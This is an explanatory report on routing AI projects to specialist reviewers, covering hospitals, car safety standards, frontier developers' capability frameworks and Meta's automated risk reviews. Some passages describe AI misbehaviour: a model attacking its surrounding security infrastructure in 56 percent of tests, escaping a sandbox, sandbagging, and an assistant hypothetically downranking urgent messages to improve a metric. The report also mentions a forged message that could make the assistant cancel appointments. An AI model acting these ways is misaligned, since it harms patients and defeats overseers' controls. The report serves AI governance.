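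Before the consultation, NHS England held 11 focus groups with manufacturers, care providers, clinical safety officers and other experts. All of them wanted to keep the requirements mandatory but found gaps, including in the governance of AI and in how complex systems interact. Participants widely supported tiers like those for medical devices, with stricter requirements for riskier products.

Triggers and tiers can work together. An organization can require a clinician to review every health IT system, and use a clinical risk rating to decide how thorough each review is. Because the rating covers only clinical risk, good security or privacy can't lower it.

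### Cars and industrial control: more independence for greater risk

Functional safety engineers, who work on cars and industrial machinery, already combine the two. They deal with the danger that an electronic system will malfunction and hurt someone. Under ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, they rate each hazard separately, so a harmless radio doesn't lower the rating for brake failure. The rating depends on how badly the hazard could injure people, how often the dangerous driving situation arises and how easily those involved could avoid harm. The levels run from D, the most demanding, down to A, and hazards below A need only ordinary quality management.

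The level then determines how independent the safety assessor must be. At level A, ISO 26262 does not require a functional safety assessment. At level B, it recommends one by someone other than the author of the work. At level C, the assessor must come from a different team and report to a different direct superior. At level D, the assessor must come from a different department or organization, with separate management, resources and authority over release.

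IEC 61508, the general standard from which ISO 26262 developed, has a similar scale for industrial control systems. One independent person can assess a system at the lowest level, but a system at the highest level requires an independent organization. At the levels in between, the choice depends partly on how new and complex the design is.

This uses independence more precisely than any of the government schemes that sort AI projects by consequences. The assessor is always a specialist in functional safety, but must be more independent of the people who want to ship the product as the danger increases. Suppliers also have a commercial reason to comply. ZVEI's *Best Practice Guideline*, from the German electronics industry's association, notes that most contracts for car electronics explicitly require ISO 26262.

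ZVEI adds that compliance is not generally enough to make a product safe. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, so a camera that works as designed but misidentifies a shadow as a pedestrian falls under a separate standard, ISO 21448. The hospital's assistant could likewise rank a message badly without a software fault. An organization that borrows the scale should apply it to wrong outputs as well as malfunctions.

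In the car standard, the level also depends on how often a dangerous situation arises, so a deadly but very rare one can end up at a low level. Car makers know a good deal about how often drivers meet ice or heavy traffic. A hospital trying out its first AI agent has no comparable experience and would do better to set the level by severity.

### A college's routing map

Most of these triggers come from separate laws and professions. The *Routing Graph* from Santa Fe College in Florida puts a complete set on one page. It lists 15 facts about a proposed use of AI and, for each one, the reviewers, the likely tier, the possible decisions and the evidence the applicant must supply. The table shows seven of the 15.

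| Fact about the project | Who reviews it |
|---|---|
| Public or no college data, no vendor, no link to college systems, little or no effect on decisions | Supervisor or department approver |
| Unknown type of data | Data steward |
| Outside vendor | Procurement, IT security, legal or compliance staff, data steward or owner |
| Student records | Registrar or records owner, data steward, IT security, and legal or compliance staff if applicable |
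| High or consequential effect on decisions | Data owner, legal or compliance staff, governance body, business owner |
| Agent | IT security, data owner or steward, process owner, and the governance body for sensitive data or write access |
| Autonomous action | IT security, data owner, process owner, legal or compliance staff, executive sponsor, governance body |

A project's tier doesn't determine who reviews it. IT security reviews any project with an outside vendor, even though the college assigns no fixed tier to these projects. The triggers for agents depend on what the finished system may do, not on how capable the underlying model is.

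The college deals sensibly with missing information. If an applicant doesn't know what type of data a project will use, the data steward joins the review, and the only possible decisions are to ask for more information or escalate the request. Canada's questionnaire does the opposite, giving an unknown answer the lowest score.

The required evidence also matches the trigger. For example, someone who proposes an agent must list the tools it may use, the limits on its actions and the points at which a person must approve them. A security reviewer can start from that list but would get little help from a general statement that the project is "high risk". Unconditional approval is a possible decision for only three of the 15 triggers.

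Many of the reviewers on the map, however, are not specialists. A supervisor, an executive sponsor and a business owner can judge whether the project is useful and take responsibility for it, but they are not independent of it, since they may all want it to succeed, and they are not experts in a particular risk. The specialists are IT security, the legal staff, and the people who look after data and records. Most of the other reviewers are managers.

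### Duplicate reviews

One objection to separate triggers is that they duplicate work. IT security appears under ten of Santa Fe College's 15 triggers. The EDPB's template for privacy assessments has a security section that requires an organization to consider unauthorized access and the alteration or loss of data, which a good threat model also covers. People in NHS England's focus groups wanted less duplication even between the two clinical safety standards.

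Some of this is easy to fix. An organization can merge the lists of reviewers, so that ten triggers for IT security lead to one security review. The team can write one description of the system and its data for all the reviewers. Article 35 already lets one privacy assessment cover several similar uses of data with similar high risks.

The reviewers' judgments are harder to merge. The AEPD recommends that the data protection officer and the security officer coordinate but keep their roles distinct. The security officer may want detailed logs of everything users do, to catch attackers, and the data protection officer may object to them. If one person did both jobs, the rest of the organization might never hear about the disagreement.

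Separate reviews still take time. Microsoft lists extra development effort, slower systems and the work of human approval among the drawbacks of thorough threat modeling. A small hospital could easily spend more staff time reviewing a minor tool than the tool would save in a year. It can reduce that time by setting narrow triggers, but then some projects that need a specialist won't get one.

### Hazards that combine

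More seriously, each specialist may judge one hazard correctly while nobody considers the hazards together. The appointment reminders in the worked example score 2 on all four hazards. A score of 3 triggers a review, so no specialist reviews the project, even though the AEPD's formula rates it as very high risk. Separate triggers can therefore miss a project with several moderate hazards, just as a total score can miss one with a single severe hazard.

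The AEPD's formula may exaggerate the danger, since any four medium risks reach the top level even if they are unrelated. But the AEPD is right that risk factors are not "watertight, isolated compartments" and that their effects can add up or multiply. It recommends tracing how one part of a system passes risk on to another.

Microsoft's security staff find that AI systems often fail where components meet and nobody has made clear who controls what. Suppose a forged message makes the hospital's assistant cancel other patients' appointments. The security reviewer might rate the flaw minor because no data leaves the hospital. A clinician would consider it serious if one of those patients was waiting for a cancer scan, but might never learn that an outsider could cancel the appointment.

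An organization can reduce this risk with one more trigger. Whenever a project brings in two or more specialists, or scores moderately on several hazards, one person or group should read all the findings together. Santa Fe College's governance body has roughly this job, since it handles requests that are high-risk, novel, disputed or cross-functional. Such a group would need at least one member who could follow the technical reports, or it could only confirm that the reviews had taken place.

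### The missing alignment trigger

None of these triggers brings in an alignment reviewer. At Santa Fe College, even a system that acts autonomously goes to security, legal and data staff, several managers and the governance body. England's clinical standards have gaps on AI in general. Microsoft comes closest. It has added loss of control to the risks in its Frontier Governance Framework, but the framework is for Microsoft's most advanced models and would not apply to a hospital that buys one.

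The gap exists partly because a team knows from the start whether a project will use health records, but can't know then whether a model will pursue unintended aims, since that behavior may emerge only in testing or in use. An alignment trigger would have to rely on other facts that make such behavior more likely or more harmful.

Two facts about a project seem suitable as triggers, though neither is an established one. The first is that the system can act without a person's approval. The second is that the team will judge the system by a number the system itself can influence, such as a hospital's count of open urgent messages. A project team could check both facts while the system was still a proposal. These triggers would also send some harmless projects to review, and the organization would still have to find a qualified reviewer.

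### What the hospital's assistant would trigger

If the hospital group were in the EU, the assistant would clearly trigger a privacy review because it would use health data on a large scale, one of the three cases in which Article 35 always requires an assessment. It would also score people by their health and use new technology. The data protection officer would have to advise before the assistant processed its first real message. UK law has a version of this article, *Data protection impact assessment*, so a hospital group in England would have a similar duty.

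The assistant would also need a threat model because it reads text from outsiders, can access sensitive records and can change the appointment book. Under Microsoft's guidance, the hospital group would separate patients' messages from the assistant's instructions, limit its access to the booking system and require confirmation for high-risk actions. The group would have to add its own rule requiring a security reviewer.

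In England, if the assistant counted as a health IT system, the hospital group would need a clinical safety officer for its use of the assistant. The group would probably also count as the assistant's maker and need a clinical safety officer in that role too. Because a missed emergency could kill someone, if the group borrowed the idea of independence levels from ISO 26262, the officer would not report to the manager who wanted the assistant released.

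Santa Fe College's map would produce a longer list. If patients' records replaced students' records and the data were classed as confidential, the assistant would set off about ten triggers and bring in 12 kinds of reviewer. None of them would have to be a clinician, because a college has little need for one, so a hospital that copied the map would have to add a trigger for clinical review. The hospital might avoid the autonomous-action trigger, whose likely tier is "Restricted or Prohibited", by having staff confirm each booking.

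This project would have a high overall score. With 4 for clinical harm, 3 each for security and privacy, and 2 for unintended aims, the assistant would reach 75 percent of the maximum. But suppose the team removed the booking function and the access to records and ran the model on the hospital's own computers. The scores for security, privacy and unintended aims might each fall to 1, and the total to 44 percent. A missed blood clot would be just as dangerous as before, and perhaps more likely, because the assistant could no longer see the patient's history. The clinician would still review the smaller version under the trigger rule.

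The full version would need someone to settle a conflict between the reviewers. The privacy reviewer might want to block access to old notes that most requests don't need, but the clinician might want them available because one records an earlier blood clot. The assistant could perhaps read a short list of past diagnoses instead of the full notes, but the two reviewers would have to discuss the design to find that solution.

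## Sorting by what the model can do

The reasons specialists would need to review the hospital group's assistant, such as its access to health records, all come from the group's own plan. The company that trained the underlying model could not have listed these reasons, because it sells the same model to hospitals, law firms and game studios, and many of these customers' projects did not exist when training began.

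Frontier developers therefore sort by capability. They test what a model can do, and if it performs well enough in a dangerous field, they bring in specialists and add stricter safeguards, whatever customers want the model for. They argue that a stated use offers little protection. If a model could guide a novice through making a biological weapon, one user who lied about their purpose would be enough to cause a disaster, and someone who stole the model would not have to state a purpose.

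Some skills also serve good and bad purposes equally well. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and exploit them without human help. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the published account of the model's tests, says this ability is valuable to people who defend software but could also speed up attacks. A reviewer who asked only about the intended use would be told that the model was for defense and would learn little about the danger.

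### The capabilities that developers track

Several frontier developers have published frameworks of this kind, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025, and the company was still applying its thresholds in September 2026. Google DeepMind published the third version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* in September 2025. Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) outlines the company's *Frontier Governance Framework*.

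| Developer | Capabilities or risks tracked | Who advises | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Known chemical and biological weapons; novel ones; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | Internal subject-matter experts, other staff and usually outside experts | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| OpenAI | Biology and chemistry; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders | Company leadership, overseen by a board committee |
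| Google DeepMind | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; machine learning research; misalignment | Internal experts, and outside ones as needed | The company's governance councils |
| Microsoft | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; advanced autonomy; more recently, loss of control | Internal experts and qualified outsiders | Executive officers or their delegates |

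The capabilities on these lists largely determine which professions a developer needs. OpenAI gives a model a High rating for biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what the tools available in 2021 offered, in making a known biological or chemical threat. A software engineer can't judge that, so the developer needs biologists and chemists who know which steps beginners usually fail at.

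Suitable reviewers become scarcer as the capability threshold rises. A model meets Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons if a well-funded team could use it in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there are perhaps a few hundred. Reviewers have to compare the model with those specialists, and few people outside that group could do it well.

OpenAI tracks a capability only if it meets five criteria. The capability must be measurable and have a plausible path to causing harm. The harm must be severe, new compared with what people could do without frontier AI, and either immediate or irreparable. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

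Because risks must be measurable to make the main list, it leaves out much of what an alignment reviewer studies. OpenAI places some of these risks in "research categories", which it studies but does not yet track as closely. They include a model's ability to undermine its safeguards and sandbagging, in which a model performs differently in safety tests than in real use. These may be the hardest risks to judge, and the framework's thresholds cover them least. OpenAI (2026) has since published a companion framework for European and Californian legal requirements, which covers loss of control and harmful manipulation.

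A list can also leave out the capability that turns out to matter most. Anthropic's policy has four thresholds, and none is specifically about cyberattacks. The company withheld Mythos Preview from general release largely because of its hacking skills, but said the decision did not stem from the policy. Its staff noticed the danger and used their own judgment to act on it. An organization with less experience or more commercial pressure might have decided differently.

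### From a test result to a specialist

OpenAI's handling of a model called Astra shows how a finding about a model can bring people into its review. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that Astra, which was still in development, might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the higher of the company's two thresholds. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. But OpenAI was concerned that Astra's training data had contained the answers, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently.

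Astra's perfect benchmark score was a reason to call in experts but could not replace their assessment. The experts then tested the model against a well-protected browser and operating system. Astra escaped the browser's sandbox, which separates web pages from the rest of the computer, and found a way to go from an ordinary user account to full control of the operating system. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company concluded from the benchmarks and expert assessments together that Astra was Critical.

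The finding about hacking also created work for alignment specialists. OpenAI had to guard against attackers using Astra and against Astra taking unauthorized actions by itself. Even at the High level, its framework requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use. A model that can break through security controls could also disable the monitoring that protects against every other risk. Separate triggers can miss hazards that combine, but OpenAI's rule explicitly covers this combination.

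Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold below each critical level. When a model reaches it, the company assesses more closely how near the model is to the critical level and what to do about it, bringing in outside experts if needed. At Microsoft, a high or critical rating leads to further review and safeguards before release. The rating also affects who tests the model. Microsoft generally lets development teams test their own lower-risk models for weaknesses, but sends high-risk ones to its AI Red Team, specialists from several disciplines who work independently of the product teams.

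Anthropic relies less on fixed test scores. Every three to six months, even if no model has crossed a new threshold, its subject-matter experts assess the risks and draft a Risk Report on whether the benefits of the company's models justify the dangers. Publicly releasing a significantly more capable model requires a separate analysis.

The threshold for automated research shows why Anthropic prefers arguments to scores. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if using AI to do AI research plausibly doubles the rate of progress. In the policy's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a normal year, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. Doubling the rate would fit two years' progress into one, for a gain of 9 × 9 = 81. No benchmark measures that doubling directly, so researchers,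 who are judging their own work, have to estimate how fast the field would have moved without AI.

Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in February that it was becoming harder to rule out that a model had crossed an earlier version of this threshold, and that doing so required more subjective assessments than it would like. It had already promised, when it launched Claude Opus 4.5, to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than that one, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. That is a sensible response to uncertain measurements, because the review no longer depends on first agreeing what the measurements show.

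### The people who make the decision

At all four companies, specialists assess and advise while senior managers decide. OpenAI's leadership can reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve each Risk Report and any resulting plans for development or release.

Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, normally learn of the decision afterward. Their approval is required when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models already pose similar risks. The extra check is well placed because a company under competitive pressure will find that argument tempting.

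A biologist who believes a model is too dangerous can be right and still be overruled. To make that harder to hide, Anthropic shares unredacted reports with at least 200 employees, lets staff report possible breaches anonymously, and promises to protect them from retaliation. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment of the policy's third version by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), praises the Risk Reports for their transparency but notes that they still rely largely on the company's own account of itself.

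The companies also control how much expertise they employ. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the *Financial Times* reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, while OpenAI says the team remains. Whoever is right, a framework that names an advisory group doesn't guarantee that enough specialists work under it.

### What the European code asks of evaluators

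The EU has described who should do the tests in more detail than the companies have. The European Commission published the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* in July 2025. Signing it is voluntary, but gives developers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code's chapter on safety and security applies to the most advanced general-purpose models, which the Act treats as posing "systemic risk". Under this chapter, developers must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation.

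The teams that evaluate a model must combine technical expertise with knowledge of the risk they are testing. The code gives three indications of technical expertise:

- a doctorate, recognized peer-reviewed publications, or equivalent research or engineering experience relevant to the risk
- having designed a published, peer-reviewed or widely used method of testing models for that risk
- three years' work in a directly relevant field or, where the field is new, equivalent experience with neighboring technologies

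Canada asks for peer reviewers with five years' experience but lets departments choose them from a broad range of fields. The European code accepts less experience, but that experience must relate more closely to the danger being tested. A statistician with no background in biology would therefore be a poor choice to lead a test of whether a model could help someone make biological weapons.

The code also requires a developer to give its evaluators enough time to design, run and analyze their tests, along with adequate staff, computing power and engineering support. Where appropriate, evaluators should have access to the model's internal workings and to a version with the fewest safeguards. An evaluator who can test only the public version may see it refuse a question about viruses without learning how well it could answer if the safeguards were removed.

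These requirements tie a specialist's qualifications to a risk more exactly than any of the other rules covered so far. But they apply to the developer's tests for large-scale dangers, so the expert in the relevant field might be a virologist. They would not require a clinician to examine a hospital's message-ranking tool.

### Why alignment review belongs with the model

A clinician can learn a lot about how a project could hurt patients from how it will be used, but an alignment reviewer learns less from this because a model's tendency to deceive users or ignore restrictions comes mainly from training. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues that the risk of losing control of a model depends on how carefully the developer trains it, how well the developer can see what is happening inside it, and whether the developer will hold it back when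 something looks wrong. A customer controls none of these things.

An OpenAI comparison of two models supports this view. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into another company's systems. OpenAI later used the hardest tasks from that test to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of doing its assigned work. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, attempted this in 56 percent of the tests, while Astra never did. Both models had the same tasks, so reviewing the tasks alone could not have predicted the difference.

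The figures in *Path to Astra* come from tests without the safeguards that customers get, so customers of the earlier model would have seen a failure rate far below 56 percent. But the figures show how much two models from the same developer can differ in a tendency unrelated to their listed features.

The developer also has better evidence. OpenAI's monitoring of its own research starts with detectors that examine a model's internal activity at every step of its output. When a detector flags a possible problem, other systems examine the model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that this takes about 20 percent as much computing power as the monitored work. A hospital that sends messages to a model over the internet can't see this internal activity. Even if it could, few hospitals could interpret it, and thousands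 of customers would each spend computing power on the same review.

### What the buyer still has to check

A developer's alignment review can't cover everything, because some behavior depends on the setting. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) treats misalignment that pervades a model separately from misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. The company argues that catastrophic harm is less likely to come through customers' use than through its own internal use. It acknowledges that context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

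The hospital's problem would be of this kind, but far too small for the developer's scale. An assistant that ranks doubtful messages one step lower to improve the daily count of open urgent messages could injure several patients a year. Anthropic's report is about catastrophes, and its experts don't know that the hospital keeps such a count. Because the hospital created the incentive, it has to test for the effects.

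That test doesn't require access to the model's training. The hospital could give the assistant the same few hundred messages twice, once with the daily target in its instructions and once without. If doubtful messages rank lower when the target is included, the staff have found a problem they can fix by removing it. A data analyst could run the comparison, and a clinician could decide which changes matter. The test would not catch a model that had learned the target in some other way, such as from the hospital's feedback, so the staff should also compare rankings over time.

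The buyer must also check which version of the model the developer tested. OpenAI's published cyber results for Astra came from access reserved for approved security work, and the standard product has tighter limits. Developers have good reasons to test a model at its most capable, but a buyer needs to know how it behaves with the safeguards, tools and instructions the buyer will use. A hospital that trained the model further on its own messages could not assume that the developer's findings still held.

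The developer's safeguards can also create risks. OpenAI monitors Astra-class models for unauthorized behavior and automatically stops suspicious activity. A person using ChatGPT may get the chance to review the action and continue, but when another company's software uses the model directly, the task stops. OpenAI warns that this can happen to legitimate work, even work that appears unrelated to security. If the task stopped halfway through the hospital's morning messages, some patients would have no ranking. A domain-safety reviewer should ask how nurses would notice and what they would do next.

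The work therefore divides fairly naturally between the developer, who examines the tendencies a model shows in every job, and the buyer, who examines what its own goals, permissions and instructions add. The buyer also decides whether the developer has supplied enough evidence to rely on. A hospital may need outside help with that decision, but it is much less work than studying the model from scratch.

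### Capabilities that appear late

The capability rule is hard to apply when planning a project because developers can't measure a model's capabilities before training it. They can only forecast those capabilities from earlier models and the planned increase in scale.

Anthropic has found such forecasts unreliable. Its first policy, from 2023, called for a sixfold buffer in scale, so that tests would give warning well before a model became dangerous. A year later, Anthropic reported that its techniques could not predict such a buffer with confidence and that one set of evaluations had not been designed to establish it. It has since dropped the fixed buffer. In its current policy, Anthropic acknowledges that it can't specify in much detail which future evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

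Astra shows the risk of identifying dangerous abilities late. OpenAI's framework requires the company to halt further development at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. After the July break-in and the first signs of Astra's abilities, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and held back its largest run until 28 August, while smaller-scale work continued under stricter controls. It confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and released the model broadly two days later (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026). The company had been strengthening the safeguards for weeks by then, but the model already had the dangerous skills when that work began.

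Developers answer that they act before they are certain. OpenAI says that in June 2025, when its models were only approaching the High threshold for biology, it expanded its testing and worked with external experts. Anthropic arranged a 24-hour alignment review before wide internal use of Mythos Preview because of early signs during training. Even an inexact forecast can be useful in this way. If a developer knows that its next model may be highly capable in biology, it can start looking for biologists now and lose little if the model turns out to be less capable.

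OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* also proposes an earlier checkpoint. It argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful results. The company describes full safety cases, like those in aviation or nuclear power, as a goal it has not yet reached. It has said that its approach must extend beyond the current Preparedness Framework and that it will revise the framework.

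These replies are convincing for a company that trains one large model after another. It can keep security, biology and alignment specialists on staff and adjust their workload based on each model's results. An organization that has to hire a specialist for each project benefits much less from a finding made halfway through the project.

### Modest models in sensitive uses

Sorting by capability can also miss harmful models that never come close to a threshold. A simple program with no weapons or hacking capabilities can do grave harm by denying people benefits or miscalculating drug doses. Under OpenAI's definition, an error that killed 50 patients would fall far short of severe harm.

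The developers accept this point. Anthropic says it also considers non-catastrophic risks important, and that its usage policy and research on social effects address such risks. OpenAI says it set a high bar so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work covers lesser harms. Both companies defend the capability rule as protection against a few extreme dangers, and neither claims that it could replace a hospital's own review.

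Microsoft uses both rules because it builds models and also sells products for particular uses. A highly capable model goes through the Frontier Governance Framework, and a product that meets the Sensitive Uses criteria goes through the Sensitive Uses program, even if its underlying model is unremarkable. A company in Microsoft's position needs both rules because the reviews require different specialists, such as a weapons expert to assess whether a model would help someone make nerve gas and an employment lawyer to review a recruitment tool.

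### The hospital's assistant under the capability rule

The hospital group would not train a model, so none of the four frameworks would require it to call in anyone. The rule would instead affect what the seller did before the contract.

Suppose the group chose GPT-6 Astra. Security experts would already have tested the model's hacking skills, and OpenAI's alignment staff would have examined whether it followed restrictions. The hospital would benefit from both reviews. But nobody in that process would have asked whether the assistant recognizes that a message about a sore calf could point to a blood clot, or why it needs to read psychiatric notes.

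The group might instead choose a small model that runs on its own computers. In the Boston test, one such model matched the cloud services at finding urgent messages. A model with no dangerous capabilities would get little or no review under the frontier frameworks, although a missed emergency would be just as serious. Under the capability rule, many specialists could therefore review one version of the assistant and none the other, even if both missed the same urgent messages.

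The difference would still matter to the hospital's security reviewer. An assistant built on Astra would put a model that is very good at hacking inside a network that holds medical records and controls appointments. OpenAI's safeguards reduce the danger, but the hospital should give such a model narrower permissions than it might give the small one. With the small model, the reviewer would have to ask who watches for unauthorized actions, because the hospital probably couldn't rely on a developer's monitoring system.

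The group could borrow one part of the rule and review the assistant again whenever a seller announces that a replacement model has crossed a capability threshold. The security reviewer would recheck the assistant's permissions before the hospital accepted the change, and someone would repeat the test with the daily target. The contract would have to guarantee advance notice and the right to stay on the old model while the staff did this. Otherwise the new model could be ranking patients' messages before any reviewer knew about it.

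## Letting software sort and keeping specialists for hard cases

Whichever rule a large company chooses, it has to apply it thousands of times a year. Protti, Meta's chief compliance and privacy officer for products, writes in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review at Meta* that the company conducts "tens of thousands" of risk and compliance reviews annually. Microsoft had nearly 2,500 generative AI cases in one year. Both companies now use software for part of the sorting so that specialists have more time for new or dangerous projects.

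How much software changes the review process depends on what it does. It can prepare a review by filling in forms and finding the rules that apply. It can route a project by choosing which requirements the project must meet or who will examine it. Or it can clear a project to go ahead without any specialist reading about it. The dispute is mostly about clearance, because the software then takes over a specialist's judgment. Few people object to software that fills in forms.

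### How many specialists full review would take

Protti does not say how long a review takes, so the workload estimates in the table assume that a full review takes four specialists 10 hours each. They also assume that a specialist has 1,500 hours a year for reviews and that "tens of thousands" means 30,000. The table adds an imaginary hospital group that considers 60 AI projects a year. In the last column, one project in ten gets a full review and a specialist spends an hour checking each of the others.

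| Organization | Projects a year | Specialists needed to review all fully | Specialists needed with sorting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 30,000 | 800 | 98 |
| Microsoft | 2,500 | 67 | 8 |
| Hospital group | 60 | 1.6 | 0.2 |

Sorting saves about 88 percent of the work, but a rich company could manage without it. Meta had 75,945 employees in June 2025 (Shibu, 2025, *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs*), so 800 specialists would be about 1 percent of its staff. Money and speed therefore matter to the decision at least as much as the number of specialists needed.

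Software could save specialists a lot of time just by preparing reviews, without clearing any projects itself. Meta's experts often spent hours gathering information and completing intake forms before a review could start. If software saved four of the 40 hours, Meta would need 80 fewer specialists at this assumed volume.

### The shortage of reviewers

Survey evidence supports the claim that reviewers are scarce. ISACA (2026), an association for people who work in technology risk and security, surveyed more than 1,800 privacy professionals and found that the median privacy team had shrunk from eight people to five in a year. Forty-seven percent of respondents said their technical privacy roles were understaffed, and 37 percent said the same of legal and compliance roles.

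An older survey, from spring 2024, covered AI governance more broadly and drew answers from more than 670 people in 45 countries and territories. *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (Fuelle and Sentinella, 2025) found that 37 percent of respondents had too few resources for the governance work required. It puts the share who had trouble finding qualified AI professionals at 23.5 percent in its text but 31 percent in its chart.

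People who work in a field have an interest in saying that it needs more staff, so these figures probably overstate the problem somewhat. If each full review takes one privacy reviewer 10 hours, a privacy team of five that did nothing else could do the privacy part of 750 reviews a year. Most organizations have far fewer AI projects than that, though their privacy teams also handle data breaches and new laws. A lack of skill may be harder to fix, because extra time doesn't help a reviewer who can't follow how an agent works. In ISACA's survey, 53 percent of respondents saw skills gaps among privacy professionals, most often in technical expertise.

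### Microsoft's questions and rules

A Microsoft employee who wants to release a generative AI product answers a small set of factual questions. The software uses rules that specialists can revise to turn the answers into a risk level, then automatically sends the team the matching requirements. Microsoft has added quality control to check that each assessment suits the product. Teams still submit their cases for expert guidance, so the software mainly routes projects and does not appear to clear them by itself.

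Like the Sensitive Uses criteria, factual questions are easy for non-specialists, since any developer knows whether an agent can send email. Fixed rules also give the same result for the same answers, and a specialist who finds a bad rule can correct it for all later projects.

However, the rules can only use facts that the questionnaire collects. A questionnaire written for simple chatbots would have no question about whether a system remembers earlier conversations, so reviewers would miss the risk that someone plants a false memory. Since 2025, Microsoft has tried to close this gap with its Emerging Technologies program, in which staff examine new capabilities, including memory, before formal policy covers them.

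### Meta's change from 2025 to 2026

Until 2025, people carried out almost all of Meta's privacy and integrity reviews, and a product team could not send an update to billions of users without their approval. In May of that year, NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks* described internal documents outlining a plan to automate up to 90 percent of risk assessments.

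Under the new process, a product team would complete a questionnaire and usually receive an "instant decision" from an AI system, with a list of the risks and the requirements for dealing with them. The team would then verify for itself that it had met those requirements. People could still review a project if it involved new risks or the team wanted advice, but the product team would decide whether to request this. Meta was also considering automating reviews in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people.

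Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and have little incentive to act like them. Meta evaluates product teams partly on how quickly they launch. He said some earlier self-assessments had become box-checking exercises that missed significant risks. A current employee close to the reviews called the change "fairly irresponsible".

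Krieger accepted that Meta could automate some of the work. Katie Harbath, who spent ten years working on public policy at Facebook, was more favorable. She argued that a company needs more AI if it wants both speed and quality, because people can do only so much in the time available. She added that people should still check the systems.

Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions and kept human expertise for "novel and complex issues". It also said it audited automated decisions on projects that no person had assessed. In June 2025 Rob Sherman, a privacy and AI policy leader at Meta, wrote that the company's tool flags legal and policy requirements but does not make decisions about risk, according to CPO Magazine's *Meta Announces New Layoff of Privacy Compliance Employees*.

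Sherman's description is hard to reconcile with an "instant decision". If a product team may launch once it has ticked off a list of requirements, the list has the same effect as an approval, though Meta may regard it as information for the team. The specialists' power may also have changed. EMARKETER says that The Information, a technology news site, reported in February 2025 that privacy teams might lose authority over decisions to delay launches.

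In October 2025 Meta cut jobs in its risk organization. Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* quotes a memo in which Protti told staff that, with a more automated process, "we don't need as many roles in some areas". The article gives two reasons not to blame AI alone. The published parts of the memo refer to automation in general, and Meta had hired very heavily in the early 2020s. Still, some specialists lost their jobs as Meta automated the process, rather than all being freed for harder work.

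Protti's public account from March 2026 describes a larger role for people than the 2025 documents did. He writes that AI does a first pass in most cases, while experts check its accuracy and focus on novel and high-impact problems. People also write the rules for how Meta uses and oversees the AI. He adds that Meta wants manual processes to be the fallback, which fits the earlier plan.

Protti does not specify whether experts double-check every result or only a sample. Checking every result would take much more work but would be affordable. Spending an hour on each of 30,000 reviews would take 20 specialists, and an expert would look at every project before it went ahead.

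The best argument for Meta's system is continuous checking rather than staff numbers. Its software scans proposals, looks for problems while engineers are still writing the code, and keeps monitoring products as they change. A specialist who reads a plan once can't reread the whole project after every change, and would probably miss a small later one that sent users' data somewhere new.

Meta is still subject to some outside checks. Radical Compliance reports that Meta's 2019 settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission over privacy violations requires independent audits every other year until 2039. According to the documents NPR saw, Meta's headquarters in Ireland would continue to make decisions about products and data in the European Union.

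### BCG's four lanes

The management consultancy Boston Consulting Group (BCG) proposes using a short questionnaire and automatic routing to decide which projects reach the experts (Mills, Bickford and colleagues, 2026, *AI Risk Management Needs a Better Model*). The route depends on how much damage a failure could do, whether the company has seen a similar use before, and whether it already has suitable safeguards.

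| Lane | Share of requests | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-service | At least 75% | The team follows standard safeguards without waiting for approval | An assistant that summarizes meetings and drafts follow-up emails |
| Trust but verify | Up to 20% | Reviewers quickly check what is new | An existing customer service chatbot extended to another product line |
| Strategic review | 5–15% | Experts from several fields examine the project | An assistant that drafts credit memos for small-business loans |
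| Prohibited | Not stated | The project does not go ahead | An agent that changes customers' accounts without human approval |

These percentages are advice from BCG, a consultancy. BCG published no outcome data with them, so readers can't tell how many harmful projects would pass through the fast lanes.

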